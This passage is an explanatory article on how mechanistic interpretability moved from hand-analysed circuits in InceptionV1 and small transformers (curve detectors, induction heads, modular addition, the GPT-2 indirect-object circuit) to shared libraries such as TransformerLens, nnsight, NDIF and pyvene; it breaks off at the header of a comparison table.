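# Mechanistic interpretability's move from hand-analysed circuits to shared methods and tools

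## Features, circuits and superposition in neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. An automatic training process sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters, by adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, a person can have all of them and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

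Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found that its early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. A year later Andrej Karpathy and colleagues went through the neurons of a text model by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Image and language researchers worked largely separately, and the term took hold as the two communities converged, according to Barez and colleagues. Most of the work now concerns one kind of network, the transformer.

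### What a transformer does with a prompt

Nearly all current language models are neural networks called transformers. Given some text, a transformer computes a score for every possible next piece of text. The account below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set out the view of the transformer that most interpretability researchers now use.

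To process the prompt "The capital of France is", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each of the model's layers (GPT-3 has 96) then in turn computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

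Each layer has two parts. The attention part has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At the token "is", a head gives every token so far a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1. It averages what it extracts from those positions, weighted by these shares, and adds the result to the stream at "is". This can carry information about "France" to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it. One set of weights determines which positions a head draws on and another determines what it copies from them, so researchers can study the two separately.

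The other part of a layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is made up of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its input weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the total. In the simplest version, this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then scales a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

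After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Paris" has the highest probability. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It could predict only from the current token, though, because moving information from earlier tokens requires attention heads.

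An activation is any number, or set of numbers, that a model computes internally while processing an input. For example, one neuron in layer 12 might have the value 3.2 at the token "France". Activations change from prompt to prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers need access to a model's internals as it runs to record its activations, so much of the field depends on open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma 3, whose parameters anyone can download. When a company keeps the weights private, outsiders mostly see only the model's text output.

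### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In the standard early example, from the essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 each respond to a curved edge with a radius of around 60 pixels at one particular orientation.

Features have proved harder to define exactly than to illustrate. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second requires that humans understand the property, which excludes whatever a protein-folding model may have discovered that chemists have not. They worked with the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a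 neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

However a feature is defined, researchers usually assume that a network stores it as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. If features 1 and 2 have directions w₁ and w₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, and each further feature adds another such term. Older work on word vectors had suggested something like this, since the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

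The assumption that features are directions does not hold everywhere. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong claim, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong claim has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two open-weight language models, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim has plenty of support, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Finding a direction for one feature in one model also does not show that other features or models work the same way. Lee and colleagues count dozens of papers that take the hypothesis as a premise for their methods.

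A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues found how one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights connect it positively to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and to wheel detectors in the lower part. Such a claim can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

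Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known one, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether cats and cars shared some subtle property that might explain this, and concluded that they did not. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

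### Superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Working through a small case shows how this is possible.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions but must store three features, each either absent (0) or present (1). Each feature gets an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The layer stores an input as the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. The reading for a feature is the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow, found by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the other two is −0.5. This unwanted −0.5 is the interference. A ReLU then sets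 every negative reading to zero.

| Features present | Stored point | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the recovery is perfect. With two, both come back at half strength, and with all three, the arrows cancel and none is recovered. The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely coincide. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, and the average squared error, summed over the features, is roughly 0.00015 per input. The obvious alternative is to give two features an axis each and drop the third. This gives an error of 1 whenever the third appears, or an average of 0.01 per input, which is about 66 times as much.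 If each feature is instead present half the time, the average error is 0.56 for the overlapping scheme and 0.5 for dropping a feature, so dropping one is better.

Superposition depends on the ReLU as much as on features being rare. Elhage and colleagues show that, in training, the benefit of representing each feature competes with a penalty for interference between each pair. In a linear network, the penalty for a pair is the square of the dot product. The three arrows above form six ordered pairs with a penalty of 0.25 each, so storing all three features adds 1.5 to the loss, whereas leaving one out adds 1. With a ReLU at the output, negative interference adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is present.

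"Toy Models of Superposition" also showed that networks can learn through training to represent more features than they have dimensions. Its small networks had to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so some of the interference is positive and a ReLU alone does not remove it. The network learnt to subtract a small constant before applying the ReLU.

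A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. This makes superposition plausible in large models, whose activation spaces have many dimensions, but doesn't show that it occurs. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models.

### Why single neurons looked like the wrong unit

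If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in representing several features, so a list of what each neuron responds to will include mixtures. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to correspond to single features, because nothing in the architecture makes those coordinates special. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's outputs.

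Olah and colleagues thought they had observed superposition in InceptionV1. The network has a clean car detector, and they believed that the next layer spread the car feature over a set of neurons that mainly detected dogs. Cammarata, who co-wrote the original work, withdrew this reading in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

Polysemanticity and superposition are separate ideas, a distinction made in the title of the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. For example, two neurons could store one feature as "both neurons up" and another as "first up, second down". Each neuron would respond to both features, but there would be no superposition because there are only two features in two dimensions. Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic neurons researchers observe, and it suggests looking for the underlying directions instead of cataloguing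 neurons. From 2023 on, this mostly meant using sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into many rarely active parts.

### Correlation and cause

The simplest way to find a direction is to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers can do this with a linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples, for instance to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe learns one weight for each activation, adds up the weighted activations and a constant, and classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero.

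A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues report that in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The activations represented the board relative to the player about to move, which the researchers had not tried at first.

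Even 99% probe accuracy shows only that the activations correlate with the board. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. For example, a probe might recover the number of letters in "France" from the residual stream while the model produces "Paris" without using that number. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that early researchers largely assumed a model uses whatever a probe can find.

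To show that an activation causes an output, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. For example, they can run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save an activation, and insert it at the same place during a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, that activation carries the country in a form the model uses. If nothing changes, the probe that found "France" there may have detected information the model doesn't use, or the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Probes can also guide interventions. *Probing Classifiers* describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers used a probe to adjust a language model's activations. The change had little effect on the model's predictions in general, but it improved them on sentences built to test whether a verb agrees in number with its subject.

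Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations, but they can still mislead. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found statistically significant brain activity using the standard analysis at the time. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has the same problem: probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learnt nothing.

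By 2020, Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. They described a field with no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge a result. By 2025, researchers had common code libraries, benchmarks and public collections of features. Did these shared methods develop unusually fast, and how reliable are their results?

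## Circuits worked out by hand, 2020 to 2023

Before common libraries existed, mechanistic interpretability researchers typically spent months studying one behaviour in one network. The best-documented early examples come from the Circuits thread, a series of short articles on the image classifier InceptionV1 that the online journal Distill began publishing in March 2020. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which the group behind the thread considered few enough to study one by one. The group collaborated in an open Slack channel, which had more than 600 members by January 2021.

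Olah and colleagues opened the thread with "Zoom In" and three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

"Zoom In" (2020) called all three of its claims speculative. The third, universality, holds that similar features and circuits form in different models, and it determines how useful a hand analysis is. If it is true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it from model to model. Otherwise, they have to pick a few important models and hope these stop changing every year. The paper called the evidence for universality anecdotal, as it consisted of a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, that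 had turned up in several image classifiers.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They generated images that made each neuron fire as strongly as possible. When they rotated photographs, they found that as one neuron's response faded, the neuron tuned to the next orientation responded more strongly. They also drew artificial curves of many radii and orientations and measured the responses.

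Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. After hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The neuron's strongest responses were reliably to curves, but weak responses were far more common and harder to interpret. When the team weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images.

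The team then explained how the network builds these neurons. An earlier layer contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each of them to each later one. The weights are positive along the line of the curve where the two orientations match, and negative where they oppose each other. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the team set the weights of an artificial network by hand to follow their account of the algorithm. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. This is good evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, though the original network also has many smaller weights whose role the team had not worked out. They planned a third article comparing curve detectors across models, which would have tested universality, but it is not in the thread's list of articles.

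Even at ten neurons a month, analysing all of InceptionV1 would take more than 80 years. Cammarata and colleagues anticipated this worry and replied that the basic function of a family of neurons is usually clear at a glance. They had understood the basics of curve detectors the first time they saw them, and had spent the months checking that understanding and working out details. They could see a neuron's function this quickly only because they had software that displayed the neurons.

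### Lucid and OpenAI Microscope

It is tempting to think that researchers first worked by hand and that the tools came later. For image models this is wrong. Lucid, an open-source library that OpenAI helped to maintain, already generated pictures of what a neuron responds to. In April 2020, the month after "Zoom In", OpenAI released Microscope, a website with such pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight leading vision models, according to InfoQ (2020). (The announcement of OpenAI's *Microscope* gives the number as eight in one place and nine in another.)

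Microscope saved other researchers from having to make the pictures themselves, which could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors for a whole set of models. It also gave each neuron its own web address, so someone who thought that neuron 447 in layer 4c detected cars could link to it, and a sceptic elsewhere could look at the same neuron within seconds. OpenAI added that this would end confusion over which of the five versions of InceptionV1 people were discussing.

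In 2020, vision researchers shared a library, a set of models and a public browser, but they had no common way to decide whether an explanation was right. "Zoom In" describes some researchers asking for a benchmark and others for user studies, but it favours treating each circuit as a falsifiable claim about one network.

### Starting again with transformers

Most of these tools did not carry over to language models. Lucid generates an image by adjusting its pixels in small steps that make a neuron fire more strongly. Text can't be adjusted in small steps because each token comes from a fixed list. The weights were also harder to read. In InceptionV1, the weights between two neurons form a small picture that shows which positions matter, whereas in a transformer the prompt affects which positions exchange information.

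Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found it much harder to form hypotheses about MLP neurons in language models than they had hoped after the InceptionV1 work. For "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", they left out the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and studied models with only one or two layers of attention heads.

A one-layer model of this kind turned out to be a very large table. By multiplying a head's weight matrices together, the team could read off how an earlier token and the current one jointly change the score of each possible next token. One head raised the scores of "in mind" and "at bay" after an earlier "keep". Because separate weights control where the head attends and how it affects the output, it also had to raise the scores of the incorrect phrases "in bay" and "at mind". The weights thus explained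 an error that would have looked baffling from the model's outputs alone. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such matrix has 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to take in.

Anthropic built replacements for the lost tools. A system called Garcon gave its researchers access to the activations and parameters of models of any size. They used it to build an internal website where they could edit a text and watch the activations change, which they described as very important to their thinking. The website did for language models some of what Microscope had done for vision models, but only people at Anthropic could use it. Outsiders got an article about Garcon and one library, PySvelte, for making interactive diagrams. They lacked tools partly because transformers needed new methods and partly because they couldn't use most of Anthropic's.

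Private code also has fewer people checking it. After publication, the team learnt of a bug in a library they had written for fast matrix arithmetic. The bug had made one diagram show fewer connections between attention heads than the model had, so they published a corrected version.

### Induction heads

The main discovery in the two-layer models was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a first-layer head adds information about the preceding token at each position, so the residual stream at "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head in the second layer attends mostly to positions that carry this record, in this case "sat", and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, so one-layer models don't have it. It also works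 on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it can't depend on the model having memorised which words go together.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads explain a broader effect called in-context learning, in which language models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token and the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply during the same short period early in training when induction heads formed. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also happened at that time.

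Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small attention-only models, since disabling the heads removed much of it. For large models their evidence was mainly correlational, and they warned that something else might explain the correlation. Other researchers soon reproduced the general results about induction heads, which makes the existence of these heads one of the better cases for universality. The claim that they account for most in-context learning in large models has weaker support.

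### A network that adds on a circle

The most complete explanation of the period concerns a much smaller problem, addition that wraps around as it does on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition with 113 positions instead of 12, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

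The team worked out the algorithm from the weights:

1. The network turns each input number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sine and cosine of this angle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the values for the two inputs a and b using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
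3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and less than 1 otherwise.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which leaves little margin. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. A wrong answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency generally scores much lower at others.

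Nanda and colleagues could check this account with unusual precision. A weighted sum of the five cosine waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with this sum cut the error on unseen pairs to about a fifth, so the part left out was mostly noise. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also found that the algorithm developed gradually during training, well before the jump in accuracy, which came when the network shed what it had memorised.

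Even this result generalises only partly. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes the same algorithm in a different architecture, a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had found that changing the training settings could produce a different circuit for the same task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that other operations are also harder to explain exactly, because many lack a neat formula to compare the network with.

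### One sentence through GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attempted something similar in a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The team called this task indirect object identification (IOI). To measure performance, they subtracted the logit for the wrong name ("John") from the logit for the right one ("Mary"). Across 100,000 such sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

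They searched for the responsible heads with a method they named path patching, starting at the output and working backwards. For each sentence they made a second version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. They then ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it sent in the second version. If Mary's lead over John shrank, the head was contributing directly to the answer. Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. The team then looked for earlier heads that influenced those few, and repeated the process until they reached the input.

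The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence, five of the classes do most of the explaining:

1. At "went", two *previous token heads* record that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", three *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Four *induction heads* find the same repetition by way of "went".
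3. At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) pick up this signal from the second "John". They change what the next heads attend to, steering them away from "John".
4. Also at "to", three *name mover heads* attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The signal in step 3 was more about the repeated name's position than about which name it was. When the team replaced the name information with that of a random name, Mary's average lead fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they reversed the position information instead, her lead fell to −0.99, putting "John" ahead.

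The team did not expect the other two classes. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. The team speculated that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. They found the last class when they disabled all three name movers and Mary's lead dropped by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the team added eight of them to the circuit as *backup name mover heads*.

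### How good was the explanation?

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. One is faithfulness, which means that the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model. To measure it, they replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit recovered 87% of the original logit difference. That figure covers only attention heads, because the team left all the MLP layers running. The model could not do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer was disabled, and what these layers contribute remained unexplained.

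Completeness requires that the circuit and the full model also behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. The circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1%. It did well on completeness when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They had evidently missed parts of the mechanism.

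A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why one score is not enough. The team built the simpler circuit from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers, among others. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. The smaller circuit therefore scored better on faithfulness, but it failed when the team removed random sets of heads from it, because it had no backups.

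The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about new prompts. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead did not cause this problem. The team conceded that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their account did not cover.

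"Interpretability in the Wild" based its account of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small on sentences built from 15 templates. Commenting on follow-up research in February 2023, Chris Olah noted that the circuit had been analysed only on a narrow range of text. In a brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, a small set of heads also directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to either name. Individual parts generalised better than the whole circuit, but a head's role in one study did not establish its role in another. The induction heads in GPT-2 small passed the standard test on repeated random tokens, yet in this circuit they mark a duplicated name instead of predicting the next word.

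### What other researchers could reuse

By 2023 authors were sharing a good deal, but each team shared different things and had its own idea of success.

| Study | Network | What the authors made public | How they judged the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | InceptionV1 | Figures that readers could reproduce in online notebooks | Several kinds of evidence, including a hand-built copy |
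| Mathematical framework | Attention-only models of one or two layers | A visualisation library and a description of Garcon | Agreement between weights and theory, and disabling parts of the model |
| Induction heads | 34 transformers | A table of results by model | Six arguments, weaker for large models |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | Code for all experiments | Faithfulness, completeness and minimality |
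| Modular addition | One-layer transformer | Code and interactive figures | Variance explained, and removing frequencies |

The 55% for the curve neuron, the 87% for the IOI circuit and the 95% for modular addition measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the three explanations. The effort behind each explanation is also hard to compare. The curve team reported months of work, and Wang and colleagues wrote that they had skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

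Of these studies, the IOI circuit became a common test case because anyone can download the model, the task has a one-word answer, and the study came with code and a list of heads that other researchers could try to recover. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with. That familiarity makes the task less suitable for testing AI systems that look for circuits by themselves, since they may recall the published result instead of finding it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 lists the main classes of heads and what they do. The answer credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, and at the University of California, Berkeley.

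## Shared libraries for changing activations and finding circuits automatically

The hand analyses of 2020 to 2023 covered very different networks, but most of their experiments used the same few operations: run a model, record its activations, change one of them and see how the output changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with Garcon, the company's internal tool. When Neel Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, there was plenty of open-source software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. Nanda wrote the TransformerLens library in 2022 to fill this gap. It borrows much of its interface from Garcon, and Nanda and colleagues used it in their study of modular addition.

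### Recording an activation and overwriting it

Take the earlier experiment of moving an activation between prompts about France and Italy, this time in GPT-2 small. With TransformerLens, it has five steps:

1. Load the model. The researcher types a name such as "gpt2", and the library downloads the weights and sets the model up.
2. Choose where to attach hooks. A hook is a function that the software calls whenever the computation reaches a particular place in the model. It can copy the activation there or replace it. The library gives each place a name, so `blocks.6.hook_in` is the residual stream as it enters the seventh layer (the count starts at 0).
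3. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and cache the activations. One command attaches the copying hooks, runs the model and returns the logits together with a table of activations.
4. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is", with a hook that overwrites one activation at "Italy" with the one saved from "France". The layers after it compute as usual, but from the changed value.
5. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the unchanged runs.

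This is activation patching. Researchers usually express the result as a score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The clean run uses the French prompt, the corrupted run uses the Italian prompt, and the patched run uses the Italian prompt with one activation copied from the clean run. Suppose the clean difference is 4, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable as "Rome", and the corrupted difference is −2, which makes "Rome" about 7 times as probable as "Paris". If the patched difference is 2.5, the score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, which means this one activation restores three-quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

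The scores of different activations need not add up to 1. If two attention heads can each supply the answer alone, patching in either one gives a score near 1. In the reverse experiment, which puts one Italian activation into the French run, the other head still supplies "Paris", so neither head seems to matter. The indirect object identification circuit contains backup heads that behave much like this. The choice of prompts also limits what patching can detect. Because both prompts ask for a capital, the parts of the model that recognise the question have nearly the same activations in both runs, so patching them changes little even if they are essential.

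### Why TransformerLens stopped rewriting models

The names in step 2 were the library's main attraction and, for a long time, its main drawback. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens fitted every supported model into the library's own transformer implementation, so code written for GPT-2 would run on Llama with hardly a change. But volunteers had to reimplement each new architecture and check the result against the original, and any discrepancy could become a bug. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, called this the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. New models came out faster than volunteers could add them, and the list of open requests kept growing.

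Some discrepancies are hard to avoid. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many MLPs, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones a token goes through. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the logit error in tests on Mixtral, one such model. This is small compared with the logit differences in most circuit studies, but higher than normal for the library.

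Version 3, released in April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which runs the original code from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, with an adapter for each architecture. The adapter records which parts of that code are the attention, the MLP and so on, and attaches hooks under the standard names. According to Larson, version 3 launched with 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families for version 2. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model.

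At launch, the new version lacked the old version's option for spreading a model over several graphics processors. Its support for Mamba, a kind of network that carries a running state forward instead of using attention, is experimental, and the main test suite does not cover it.

TransformerLens version 3 also changes the activations researchers record. Earlier versions adjusted the weights on loading, for example by centring what each layer adds to the residual stream. This altered the activations but not the model's predictions. Version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode, according to the library's migration guide. Two researchers who cache the same activation from the same model on the same prompt can therefore get different values if their versions or settings differ, and a probe trained on one set may not work on the other.

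Very few people maintained this code, though a lot of research depended on it. *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a 2025 appeal on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, asked for $10,000 to pay the maintainer, Bryce Meyer, for two months and $3,000 for a mentee. Nanda, who no longer worked on the library, paid for Meyer's two months. One supporter counted more than 500 public repositories that relied on the library.

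### nnsight, NDIF and pyvene

The library nnsight, from a group led at Northeastern University, wraps any network written in PyTorch, the programming framework behind most open-weight models, and lets researchers refer to the network's parts directly without rewriting it. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie". This takes three lines of code, compared with six for hooks in plain PyTorch.

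The disadvantage is that each model keeps its own module names. In nnsight's examples, GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`, so code for one does not run on the other unchanged. A separate package, nnterp, adds standard names.

In its 2024 design, nnsight recorded the researcher's instructions as an intervention graph before running them. The graph lists the operations and where each one reads from the model and writes back to it. The software could save this graph as a file and send it to another computer, which made possible a remote service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NDIF keeps large models loaded on a computing cluster, runs the graphs researchers send, and returns only the values they asked for. Many people can share one copy of a model because nobody's experiment permanently changes it. Garcon let its users run arbitrary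 code, so each needed a separate copy.

The argument for NDIF was that researchers were studying models much weaker than the best ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory, which few academic groups have. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded the project $9 million, several hundred times what Meyer was asking for. NDIF is free for researchers, according to its *Get Started* page, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models. Researchers cannot use NDIF to study GPT or Claude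 models, because their weights are private.

In 2024, speed was little reason to choose one library over another for models that fit on a local machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used four libraries to patch activations on 32 indirect-object sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, and each took about a third of a second. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load the model, probably because it had to convert the weights to its own format, while the others took 4.5 to 6 seconds. Running models remotely on NDIF was faster than running them locally for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

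The third library, *pyvene*, came from Stanford. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) complained that most intervention code was written for a single project and was hard to extend or share. In pyvene, a researcher describes an intervention in a short, fixed format that specifies the layer, the component and the kind of change. The researcher can save this description with the model and post both on Hugging Face. With about 20 lines of code, Wu and colleagues reproduced the main figure of a 2022 study of where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

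They also designed pyvene to work on recurrent networks. A recurrent network reuses the same component for every token, so an ordinary hook fires at every step. The library counts the steps and intervenes only at the chosen one. Wu and colleagues say this flexibility makes pyvene less computationally efficient, and in 2024 they had not yet worked out how to spread interventions over several processors.

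One of their experiments shows why a library for interventions is more than a convenience. They gave Pythia 6.9B, an open-weight model, sentences such as "Sarah walked because she" and looked for where the model represents gender. Linear probes reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position. They then trained an intervention to find a direction along which swapping values between two sentences would switch the pronoun. This worked at far fewer layers and positions, so the probes had mostly found information that the model was not using there. Trained interventions also need checking, because patching along a direction can change the output through a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024.

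| Library | How the researcher specifies a change | Models | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
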